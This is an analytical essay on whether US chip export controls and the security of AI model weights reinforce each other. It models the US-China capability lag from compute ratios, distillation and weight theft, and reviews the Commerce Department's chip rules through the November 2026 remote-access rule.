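# Do chip export controls and the security of AI model weights depend on each other?

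## Chips, weights and the two restrictions

US chip export controls are government rules that require a licence to sell or ship advanced AI chips, or the tools to make them, to named countries, including China. Some lawmakers want the rules to cover renting chips as well. Weight security means the measures American AI companies take to stop anyone, including foreign hackers and their own employees, from copying the weights, which are the files that make up their best models. Both restrictions are meant to keep the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date, away from rivals for as long as possible. Critics have called each restriction pointless without the other.

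### What the chips do

A large AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the weights. The developer feeds in text piece by piece, the model guesses the next piece, and every weight shifts slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After trillions of repetitions, the model can write working code. In a second stage, called reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model problems with checkable answers and strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Inference is the use of the finished model. The weights stay fixed, and the chips run each request through them.

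Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and an AI chip is a processor that does many of these multiplications at once. People in the field call the total capacity "compute".

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or a piece of one) and inference takes two. Training a model of 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists Nvidia's GB200 chip at 2,500 trillion operations a second in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a filing with the US Commerce Department. If the chips sustain 40 per cent of that, 10,000 of them can finish the training in about a week. The model then needs only 200 billion operations for each token it reads or writes, so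 a few chips can serve a few users. But inference continues for as long as the model is in use. Once the model has processed 30 trillion tokens, three times the amount it was trained on, inference has used as much compute as training did.

Developers want ever more compute because of scaling laws. Other things equal, more training compute gives a better model, and the improvement is smooth enough to plan around. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives an invented example in which a $1 million model solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. Amodei adds that AI companies own many more chips than their headline models used. The rest go on experiments and on training runs that fail or are never made public. A country short of chips therefore has less capacity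 for big training runs, for serving users and for experiments.

Some chips suit one of these uses better than another. Amodei describes Nvidia's H20, which the company could still sell to China when he wrote, as weaker for training but better for inference (producing answers). A rule aimed only at training can therefore leave plenty of chips available for inference.

### Why a file can be copied and a chip cannot

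The weights contain everything that training achieved. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) says the file for a leading model is several terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls stealing it "non-trivial but possible". A thief gets the model's capabilities without the team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that produced them, and can modify the model or build on it. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft.

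Chips are physical objects, so smugglers gain only the chips they move. Toner points out that a stolen chip design is of limited use to anyone without access to leading-edge factories, and the Taiwanese company TSMC runs the overwhelming majority of those. Amodei thinks that a buyer can hide $1 billion of trade but will struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion, and that a million chips may be physically hard to smuggle.

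Export controls that stop nine chips in ten limit the buyer to a tenth of the compute, whereas a thief who fails nine times and succeeds once gets the whole model. However, stolen weights become outdated as developers release better models, while a buyer can keep using smuggled chips to train new ones.

All of this concerns closed models, whose developers keep the weights on their own or their cloud providers' machines and sell access over the network. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run their leading models this way. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, so nobody needs to steal them. Users can run the model on their own servers, alter it, and remove any safeguards the developer trained in.

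The main Chinese developers of open-weight models are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen), Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (also called Zhipu, which makes GLM). Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* names GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro among the current leaders and notes that Nvidia now owns Hugging Face, the site where most people download open-weight models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports signs that Chinese developers have begun to keep their best models closed.

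### Four routes to a rival

A capability that exists in an American model can reach a Chinese developer, or anyone else, in four ways.

The developer can train its own model, which takes researchers, data and a great deal of compute. Chip controls act most directly on this route, and weight security does not affect it.

The developer, or a government on its behalf, can steal the weights, which weight security is meant to prevent. With stolen weights, the developer needs no compute to train that model, but it still needs chips to run it, and more chips the more users it wants to serve or automated workers it wants to run.

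Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a very large number of questions to a stronger model (the teacher) and trains its own model (the student) on the answers. AI companies do this openly with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Disputes arise when a competitor does it through ordinary customer access, in breach of the terms of service. According to Toner, distillation can shorten or replace some phases of a training pipeline but cannot take a model wholesale. The weights never leave the owner's machines, so securing them does not prevent distillation. Chip controls may help a little, since the student still has to be trained, and Anthropic argues that a developer needs some minimum amount of compute to distil effectively.

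Finally, researchers publish ideas, and any reader can use a published method that makes training more efficient. Amodei calls such methods compute multipliers. In his invented example, a twofold multiplier cuts the cost of the 40 per cent model from $10 million to $5 million. Neither chip controls nor weight security can stop a published paper from spreading. Unpublished methods also spread, and Toner observes that an algorithmic secret is often a few sentences long, short enough to send in a chat message or for a researcher to remember after changing employer.

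Amodei argues that more efficient methods make chips matter more, because companies spend the savings on bigger models. A published method therefore helps every company, but it most helps those with the most chips. This holds as long as bigger models keep being worth the money. The argument is less reassuring if the concern is a fixed dangerous capability, because each efficiency gain reduces the number of chips a follower needs to reach it.

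In practice, developers mix these routes. A developer may train a base model on its own chips with published methods, then train it further on data distilled from an American model. If a Chinese model nearly matches an American one, that alone is therefore not enough to tell which routes its developer used.

### The two claims

The case for mutual dependence rests on two claims. The theft claim is that chip controls achieve nothing if rivals can steal the weights. The publication claim is that weight security achieves nothing if rivals have the chips to train equally capable models and publish them.

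Stealing a model defeats chip controls only insofar as they were meant to keep a rival from having that model. A thief with few chips still cannot run the stolen model for many users or train its successor. How much the controls still achieve after a theft depends on how much of the value of compute lies in inference and experiments, and on how quickly the stolen model becomes outdated.

The publication claim requires more to be true. The rival must have enough chips, match the guarded model, and choose to publish its own. If it publishes an equal model a year later, guarding the weights has still protected a year's lead, which may be worth a lot or very little. The effect of publication also depends on who might steal the weights. A Chinese developer that trains an equal model has no use for the stolen original, whether or not it publishes. But a criminal group that could never train a frontier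 model gains nothing from the rival's success until the rival publishes.

Economists call two policies complements if each is worth more when the other is in force, and substitutes if each is worth less. The theft and publication claims are both extreme statements of complementarity. But chip controls and weight security may be substitutes in some cases. If chip controls left a rival with too little compute to run a stolen frontier model at any useful scale, a theft by that rival would do less harm, so weight security would be worth less.

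### Who argues what

Anthropic wants tight restrictions on both chips and access to models. Its *2028* paper describes two scenarios. In one, Washington tightens chip controls and acts against distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the other, it does neither or loosens the controls, and Chinese models trail by only a few months. In the paper's account, Chinese developers stay close through illicit or evasive access to compute, including smuggled chips and chips rented in data centres abroad (remote access), and through illicit access to models by distillation. It does not list theft of weights as a channel. Anthropic's 2025 comment to the Commerce Department, however, asked for stronger chip controls together with export restrictions on certain model weights. The company still puts more emphasis on hardware. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the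 Senate, called chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap.

Amodei's 2025 essay gives the reasoning behind that emphasis. He wrote it days after DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and strong model that many people took as proof that the controls had failed. He replied that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips to build. If China could get those chips, both countries would have such systems; if it could not, only the United States and its allies would, at least for a time. The theft claim matters to this last step, because chip counts show who can train these systems, but show who has them only if the weights stay where they were made. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) calls for slower progress on safety grounds, though in a form meant to preserve the American lead.

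Anthropic has a commercial interest in all this. It sells access to closed models, and free Chinese alternatives compete with them.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has a larger and more direct interest on the other side, since his company sells the chips. Fortune (2025) reported that he called the controls "a failure" because they gave Chinese firms the drive and the government support to speed up their own work. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports his complaint that a Chinese market worth $50 billion was all but closed to American industry. According to the text in CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*, he told House committees in December 2026 that national security should set limits and that America should always get the best chips first, and more of them than any other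 country. He wants to sell to China within those limits because restrictions give Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor, "a protected home market". He also defends open models, which create demand for chips.

Huang's argument does not depend on theft, but if he is right, it supports the publication claim, because controls that speed up the growth of a Chinese chip industry would eventually give Chinese developers the compute to train and publish equally capable models. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its big semiconductor programmes years before the controls existed. Chinese state media side with Huang. Global Times' *Jensen Huang saga to speed China’s AI self-reliance* maintains that every tightening forces a new kind of breakthrough. The Chinese government would also want Washington to believe this if the controls were hurting China. That motive is a reason to look for better evidence,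 but it doesn't show that the argument is false.

Feith (2026), an American policy specialist, told the Senate Banking Committee that reports of smuggling and loopholes call for stronger rules and tighter enforcement. Toner, another American specialist, places more emphasis on the companies' own defences. She describes model weights as the intellectual property that most needs protecting and warns that a narrow campaign against distillation could divert effort from countering other threats.

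Her CSET colleague Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, complicates both camps' arguments. In his account, American companies race to build the most capable system at any cost, while China competes for reach with free models that are good enough for many purposes. Beijing also favours domestic chips even when this causes shortages, which suggests that selling it more American chips would not end its push for self-reliance. Lohn still wants better enforcement of the chip rules, and he wants Congress to require proof that AI developers can protect their technology before giving them public support. But if China is competing for reach, publishing its models is part of its strategy, and securing American model weights would not prevent that.

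## How the two restrictions combine: a model of the follower's lag

Chip controls lengthen the United States' lead in AI, and leaks of model weights shorten it. Whether the two restrictions are complements depends on how many months of lead a given advantage in chips adds, and on whether leaks remove more of those months as the advantage grows. The small model below illustrates this using rough estimates, so the decimals in its results do not indicate precision.

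### From a compute ratio to a lag in months

Suppose that, for a developer using today's methods, the compute needed to match the frontier grows by a factor g with each year of frontier progress. Matching the frontier of a year ago then takes 1/g of the compute that today's frontier takes, and matching the frontier of two years ago takes 1/g². A follower with 1/R of the leaders' compute can match the frontier of whatever date brings that fraction down to 1/R. Hence

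lag in years = ln R / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. If g were 10, a follower with a tenth of the leaders' compute would be one year behind, and a follower with a hundredth would be two years behind.

The factor g combines two trends. The leaders use more chips every year, and better methods get more out of each chip. Better methods also help the follower, which can build last year's model with this year's methods and so needs less compute than the leaders used.

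The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has estimated both R and the lag. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, reported in December 2026 that IFP puts the top American developers' compute at roughly 16 times that of the Chinese ones, even counting chips that the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, IFP expects that advantage alone to produce a lead of about 13 months. With these two numbers, the formula gives a g of about 13. That is plausible, since it would follow if each year the leaders' compute grew fourfold and better methods slightly more than tripled what each chip achieves. But any values for R and the lag would yield some g, so these estimates calibrate the formula but don't test it.

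Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of R adds a quarter of 13 months, or 3.25 months, to the lag. If Washington halved Chinese compute overnight, Chinese models would stop improving for 3.25 months, until growth in chips and methods had made up the loss. They would then improve at the old pace, but 16.25 months behind instead of 13.

Large changes in compute therefore produce modest changes in time. ChinaTalk argues from this that American developers could give up a big share of their compute and lose less ground than people expect. In the model, giving up half would shorten their lead by 3.25 months. A long lead also requires a large compute advantage. Without any leaks, the lead of 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's optimistic scenario would require a compute ratio between 13 and about 170.

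IFP's August 2026 figures fit the formula less well. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) puts the compute ratio at about 10 and the lead at about 8 months, and relays an industry estimate that countering distillation could add another 7 months. That makes 15 months without distillation, while the formula with g at 13 gives only 10.8. A ratio of 10 and a lag of 15 months would imply that g is about 6 and that each doubling of the ratio adds 4.5 months to the lag. Part of the difference may arise because IFP's ratio compares countries and ChinaTalk's compares leading developers.

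The logarithm itself is better supported. Fist and colleagues expect that tighter controls could push the ratio well over 100, which would add "several months", and that all measures together might stretch the lead beyond two years. To reach two years, chips would have to add at least nine months to the 15. With g at 13, the formula gives about 11 months for a tenfold rise in R. If the estimates behind these calculations are roughly right, doubling R probably adds three to five months.

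### How much Chinese developers gain by following

IFP estimates that distillation recovers about half of the 13 months, or 6.5 months. It calibrated this estimate against the available evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments in distilling its own R1 model. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, compares the effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This matches the formula, in which two doublings are worth 6.5 months.

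ChinaTalk itself estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. This estimate includes benefits of following besides distillation. American developers pay a premium for new datasets and reinforcement-learning environments (sets of practice tasks). Sellers often offer the same material more widely and far more cheaply some months later, so a developer that waits can spend the savings on something else. Followers also learn which methods have worked, and may steal secrets or weights. For these reasons, ChinaTalk suspects that following is worth slightly more than 6.5 months. It also thinks that release dates understate the American lead by about two months, because OpenAI and Anthropic often delay releasing their best models.

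Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, separately reaches a similar answer in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). On evidence it calls patchy, Epoch judges that distillation could let a developer get very close to the frontier with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. In the model, a threefold saving corresponds to about five months and a tenfold saving to about 11, so IFP's figure is near the lower end of that range.

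Other estimates add less confirmation than they seem to. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports Saif Khan's view that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation, but Khan co-wrote IFP's August report. 80,000 Hours repeats IFP's numbers, and ChinaTalk builds on them. Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 gives a result close to the lag of about seven months that researchers measure, but it could still match if both estimates were several months too high or too low.

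### Three ways leaks can respond to tighter chips

Suppose that tighter controls double R from 16 to 32. Without leaks, the lag rises from 13 to 16.25 months. With leaks, the result depends on what happens to the 6.5 months that followers win back. The table shows three possibilities, with all figures in months.

| What leaks do | Lag at R = 16 | Lag at R = 32 | Gain from doubling R | Gain from stopping leaks at R = 16 | Gain from stopping leaks at R = 32 |
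|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recover half the lag | 6.5 | 8.1 | 1.6 | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| Recover a fixed 6.5 months | 6.5 | 9.75 | 3.25 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Cap the lag at 6.5 months | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 | 6.5 | 9.75 |

If leaks let the follower recover half its lag, tighter chip controls add 1.6 months to the lag that remains, compared with 3.25 months if the leaks had already been stopped. Stopping the leaks adds 8.1 months with tighter controls and 6.5 without them. The policies are complements because doing both adds 9.75 months to today's lag, while the gains from doing each alone add up to only 8.1.

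If leaks shorten the follower's lag by a fixed number of months, the value of chip export controls doesn't depend on how secure the weights are, and vice versa. A government can then judge each policy on its own merits.

If leaks cap the lag, tighter chip controls add nothing at all until somebody deals with the leaks.

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts put complementarity of this kind at the centre of their work on how firms are organised, beginning with a 1990 paper on modern manufacturing. Complementarity is always mutual, so if stopping leaks makes chip controls more valuable, chip controls make stopping leaks more valuable by the same amount. In the first row, that amount is 1.6 months.

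The cap is an extreme case that the economist Jack Hirshleifer called the weakest link. In his 1983 example, the inhabitants of a low-lying island each build a stretch of the sea wall, and the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. Here the lag is the smaller of two numbers, 13 months from compute and 6.5 from leaks, so raising the larger one changes nothing, which is the theft claim in its pure form. But the value of stopping leaks once chips are tight is highest in this row, at 9.75 months. Someone who believes in the cap therefore has a strong reason to close the leaks but little reason to abandon the controls, because the controls would determine the lag once the leaks were closed.

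In the publication claim, the weakest link is instead the follower's own training. If Chinese developers had a quarter of the American compute, they would be 6.5 months behind through their own training alone. Delaying every leak beyond 6.5 months would therefore not lengthen the American lead any further.

### Which case is closest to the truth

At a compute ratio of 16, all three cases give a lag of 6.5 months, so today's lag cannot show which case applies. Only a change in the compute ratio or in the leaks could show that.

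In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, published by an advocacy group, Mahmood (2026) credits distillation and theft with keeping Chinese developers from "falling irrecoverably behind". If the lag stayed constant while the compute gap widened, that would support this reading and look like a cap. But Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that the overall compute gap has not changed much, and that this is why the capability gap has not changed much either. If so, the steady lag is consistent with all three rows.

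The way distillation works gives further hints, but they support different conclusions. If distillation multiplies the follower's compute by the same factor however much compute it has, as the comparison with four times as many chips suggests, it recovers a fixed number of months and the policies are independent. If a follower that is further behind learns more from each answer, distillation recovers more as R grows, which is the case in the first row.

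Fist and colleagues argue the reverse. They hold that the smaller a Chinese model is relative to its American teacher, the less it can gain, so chip controls also weaken distillation. That would make the two policies substitutes in the economic sense, because each would add less to the lag when the other is in place. If leaks recover only five months at a ratio of 32, for example, tighter chip controls raise the lag from 6.5 to 11.25 months. That is an increase of 4.75 months, compared with 3.25 if there were no leaks. With the tighter controls in place, stopping distillation adds five months instead of 6.5.

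The evidence for this effect is thin. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, a version with 32 billion weights scored 62.1 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 per cent. R1 itself scored 71.5 per cent. These results show that the smaller models ended up worse, but smaller models also start out worse. Telling whether they gained less would require their scores before distillation.

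Better data on the lag may not settle the matter soon. The formula treats progress as smooth, but developers release models one at a time. The pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the usual measure is backward-looking. It counts the months since the frontier reached the follower's present capability, so it rises by a month every month in which the follower releases nothing new, then drops when the follower releases a new model. Epoch AI has recorded gaps of between four and 14 months. The three cases differ by at most 3.25 months, and swings of that size could easily hide the difference. A backward-looking measure also misses part of the effect of recent controls, since the chips that developers will fail to get next year cannot affect models they have already released.

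Changing both policies at once also doesn't reveal their separate effects. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the gap could widen to nine months. But American rules on renting out chips and defences against distillation tightened at about the same time, so even if the estimate proves right, it won't show how much each contributed.

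### Adding stolen weights to the model

The 6.5 months in the table come from distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists distillation and industrial espionage as separate Chinese strategies. The model has to account for theft of the weights in another way.

Suppose a Chinese developer steals a frontier model on the day the model's training ends. The developer's lag drops to zero, then grows by a month every month because the stolen model does not improve. Meanwhile, the developer keeps training its own models as before. With R at 16 and distillation continuing, those models are 6.5 months behind the frontier, so 6.5 months after the theft the newest one is as good as the stolen model. From then on, the theft no longer reduces the developer's lag.

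With R at 32 and a fixed recovery from distillation, the stolen model stays ahead of the thief's own model for 9.75 months. If American companies also stopped distillation, it would stay ahead for 16.25 months. A stolen model keeps its value longer when the other restrictions work better, so chip controls and weight security are complements for anyone who cares about the lead.

The two restrictions depend on each other least when theft is repeated. A developer that stole the newest model every six months would never be more than six months behind, however few chips it had for training. But it would have to succeed every time and would still need enough chips to run the stolen models.

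Fist and colleagues list preventing theft as a third way to protect the lead, after limits on compute and distillation. They argue that China could otherwise quickly erase the lead. In IFP's arithmetic, compute and distillation together account for roughly the lag that researchers observe, without assuming that any theft has already happened. But each estimate could be off by several months, so the arithmetic cannot rule out past theft.

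In this model, weight security also has limited value against groups that will never train a frontier model. If Chinese developers publish the weights of every model they make, a criminal group can download a model as good as today's best American one once the Chinese lag has passed. Stealing the American model would give the group that capability sooner, but only by the length of the lag. When chip controls lengthen the lag, they also lengthen the time that weight security can keep the capability from such groups.

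### When the goal is to limit use

The analysis so far treats the lead in months as the goal. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim expected Chinese models to catch up on capability but argued that the American advantage in total compute would still matter greatly, including for economic transformation. The lag formula leaves out this benefit of having more compute. If two countries run equally good models, the one with 16 times the chips can run about 16 times as many copies. The lag grows only with the logarithm of R, but the number of copies the follower can run falls in proportion to its chips, so doubling R by removing half of those chips also halves the number of copies.

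If the harm from theft is the chance that it happens multiplied by the number of copies the thief can run, chip controls reduce the benefit of better security. In an invented example, a thief with chips for a million copies has a 40 per cent chance of success, and better security would cut that to 10 per cent. The expected number of hostile copies would fall from 400,000 to 100,000, a reduction of 300,000. If chip controls first halved the thief's capacity, the same security measures would cut the expected number from 200,000 to 50,000, a reduction of 150,000.

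Better security also reduces the benefit of restricting chips. Halving the thief's chips prevents 200,000 expected copies when security is poor, but only 50,000 when it is good. The two policies are therefore substitutes, though neither makes the other useless. Better security still removes three quarters of the harm that remains after the thief's chips are halved. But if security costs the same with or without that cut in chips, the same spending prevents half as much harm once the cut is made.

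The result depends on harm being proportional to the number of copies. If a handful of copies is enough, for instance to search for weaknesses in one company's software, chip controls hardly affect the harm, and preventing it depends on security. If an operation needs at least 100,000 copies, cutting the thief's capacity from a million to half a million doesn't stop it, while cutting it to 90,000 does, whether or not the weights are secure.

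The two policies can therefore be complements if a government wants a long lead, and substitutes if it wants to limit the damage from a theft. The US government wants both, so which relationship matters more to it depends on whether it is more worried about losing its lead or about the damage from a theft.

### What the formula leaves out

The model's largest omission is money. R may be 16 for reasons that have little to do with export controls. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies, and cites public reports that these companies spent around a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. In the formula, a 60 per cent price difference adds 2.2 months to the lag, and a fourfold difference in spending adds 6.5. Fist and colleagues instead attribute the American advantage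 to the controls. The two views are partly compatible, because companies that cannot buy the best chips also have less reason to spend. But if the AI Futures Project is right, the controls account for a much smaller part of the lag than one would infer from the compute ratio.

The ratio also depends on how each country divides its chips. The AI Futures Project notes that both countries currently spread their chips over many AI companies and other uses. If four equal Chinese developers pooled their compute without importing more chips, while American developers stayed separate, R would fall from 16 to 4 and the lag without leaks would halve.

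Talent works like a multiplier on compute. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, by one count that Hindustan Times cites, though many work in the United States. Epoch doubts that chip scarcity will give Chinese developers an edge by making them more inventive, as some people expect, because companies with more compute can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after Epoch adjusts for purchasing power. If Epoch is right, the lag without leaks would be longer than the formula implies.

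When R is 1, the formula gives a lag of zero, which cannot be right for a developer that follows. Epoch observes that even a company that instantly understood a rival's new method would still have to train a model with it, which might take three months. Loosening chip controls can't shorten the lag below that training time as long as the Chinese developer is copying.

g and R are constants in the formula, but AI that speeds up AI research could change both the pace of progress and who benefits from it. Companies with more chips can run more copies of their best models to do research, and Epoch thinks this could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same. Theft would also have a different effect. The stolen model in the example above lost its value as the thief's own training caught up with it, but a model that can do AI research could help the thief build its successor.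 Fist and colleagues expect foreign adversaries to prioritize stealing any model that can fully automate such research. How quickly the thief could then catch up would depend largely on how many copies its chips could run.

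## How chip controls limit computing power, and the ways around them

The compute ratio R in the lag formula depends on how many advanced chips Chinese developers can buy, smuggle, rent or make. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that issues export licences, now has rules against all four. It began with sales in October 2022, and several of its later rules closed gaps that chipmakers and their customers had found in the earlier ones.

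### What the rules measure

BIS defines a restricted chip mainly by its speed, measured as total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832, above the limit of 4,800 for China.

The first rule applied only to chips that also had a fast interconnect, the link through which chips exchange data. A large training run spreads one model over thousands of chips, and slow links leave chips idle while they wait for data from the others. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links but the same calculating speed.

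The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended those sales. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), the rule dropped the interconnect test and added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. Without the density limit, a buyer could have assembled the same computing power from more, smaller chips. The rule also required a licence for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company took delivery.

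Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, stayed just under the new limits. It has about a seventh of the H100's processing speed but faster memory, which TPP doesn't count. The faster memory makes it strong at inference, because a chip has to read the model's weights from memory to generate each token, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic.

In December 2024, BIS introduced new controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and updated its definition of the advanced chips whose production the rules try to limit (Holland & Knight, 2024). AI chips use HBM, a stack of memory chips packaged beside the processor. The definition includes logic chips (processors) of the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer, along with dense kinds of memory.

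Many of the tools for making such chips come from the Netherlands and Japan. BIS claims authority over some of them through its foreign direct product rules. A foreign-made tool can need an American licence if its maker used controlled American software, technology or production equipment, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*. BIS also added over 140 companies to its Entity List, which bars them from receiving American technology without a licence.

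| Date | Main US steps |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts chips that exceed limits on both speed and interconnect, and tools for advanced chipmaking |
| November 2023 | BIS drops the interconnect test, adds performance density and covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries |
| December 2024 | BIS restricts HBM and more chipmaking tools |
| January 2025 | BIS tightens checks on orders to foreign chip factories and issues a worldwide licensing framework |
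| April 2025 | The government requires a licence for the H20, which stops sales |
| July–August 2025 | The government agrees to license the H20 after all, in return for 15 per cent of the revenue |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider licences for the much faster H200 case by case |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access, adds licence countries and tightens foundry rules |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres already renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies need a licence to continue |

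The H200 decision departed furthest from the original policy. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the limit, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had previously presumed it would refuse a licence for any chip that fast. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption.

The worldwide framework of January 2025, which also covered the weights of some models, never took practical effect. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports. That decision left companies unsure whether the 2023 license requirement for Chinese subsidiaries abroad still applied. BIS did not confirm that it applied until 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend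 to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

### The November 2026 rule

For most of this period, a Chinese developer could remotely train a model on chips in Malaysia that it could not legally own. BIS had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network is not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

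The interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (RIN 0694-AK50) changed this on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) identifies renting, diversion through third countries, and manufacture at foreign foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) as three routes the rule is meant to close.

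A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will give Chinese companies rented access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is equivalent to 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 758 H100s would take over seven months to complete the example training run that 10,000 GB200s could finish in about a week. A developer that stays below the threshold can still run experiments and serve some users, but it can hardly train a frontier model.

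Splitting the order among several sites doesn't necessarily help. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the compute of data centres that share resources or balance workloads, and that the rule also covers middlemen who train models for Chinese companies. A developer could probably still rent small clusters from unconnected operators. These clusters would be of little use for one large training run, whose chips must exchange data constantly, but they could work for inference, where each request can run separately.

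The supplier must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't say, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that an operator needs authorization if it later starts renting those chips to Chinese companies above the threshold. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence (the February deadline in the table), according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

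BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, to prevent diversion. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that exports to the United Arab Emirates have a separate licence requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies.

The foundry provisions make it harder for a Chinese chip designer to have its chips made abroad by disguising what they are. An earlier Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), already required foundries to make additional checks, but it let them clear some chips on technical grounds, such as having fewer than 30 billion transistors. The new rule narrows these grounds and requires a licence unless BIS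 recognises the designer as approved or authorized.

The rule has large exceptions. It doesn't cover chips inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent those. BIS will judge applications case by case, which leaves it free to approve many of them. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) also describes an exclusion for systems that recommend products or posts to users, as long as they contain no generative model.

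The new rule's legal basis may be weak. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had lobbied for a law, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked this power. BIS now also interprets its 2023 rule as having covered some of these rentals all along. This could expose companies to penalties for business that BIS's opinions had seemed to permit, which makes a court challenge more likely. The firm also notes that, according to BIS, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the new rule. BIS, which would have to enforce it, may not have wanted it.

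### Permitted chips and stockpiles

The U.S. House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated how China obtains chips and the tools to make them. The committee wants stricter controls, and it wrote before the November rule. It expects H200 sales to be the most important lawful channel. After BIS made these sales possible in January 2026, Beijing approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and press reports suggested that more than 400,000 chips could reach leading Chinese companies. Chinese cloud providers had reportedly ordered hundreds of thousands more.

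These are approvals and orders, and deliveries may be much smaller. Huang complained that the Chinese market was all but closed to American industry, which suggests that Nvidia is not shipping H200s on that scale. The licences also cap volumes and require customer screening and testing in the United States.

H200 sales to China lower the compute ratio, R, almost entirely by adding to Chinese compute. The committee argues that every H200 for China uses memory and factory capacity that American companies need. That may be true, but the loss to American companies has little effect on R. If American compute is 100 units and Chinese compute is 10, selling China 2 more units lowers R from 10 to 8.3. If those 2 units also come out of American compute, R falls to 8.2.

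Stockpiles are harder to count. The A800s and H800s that Chinese companies bought before November 2023 remain in use or in storage, as do the H20s they bought later. These chips lose value as newer ones appear.

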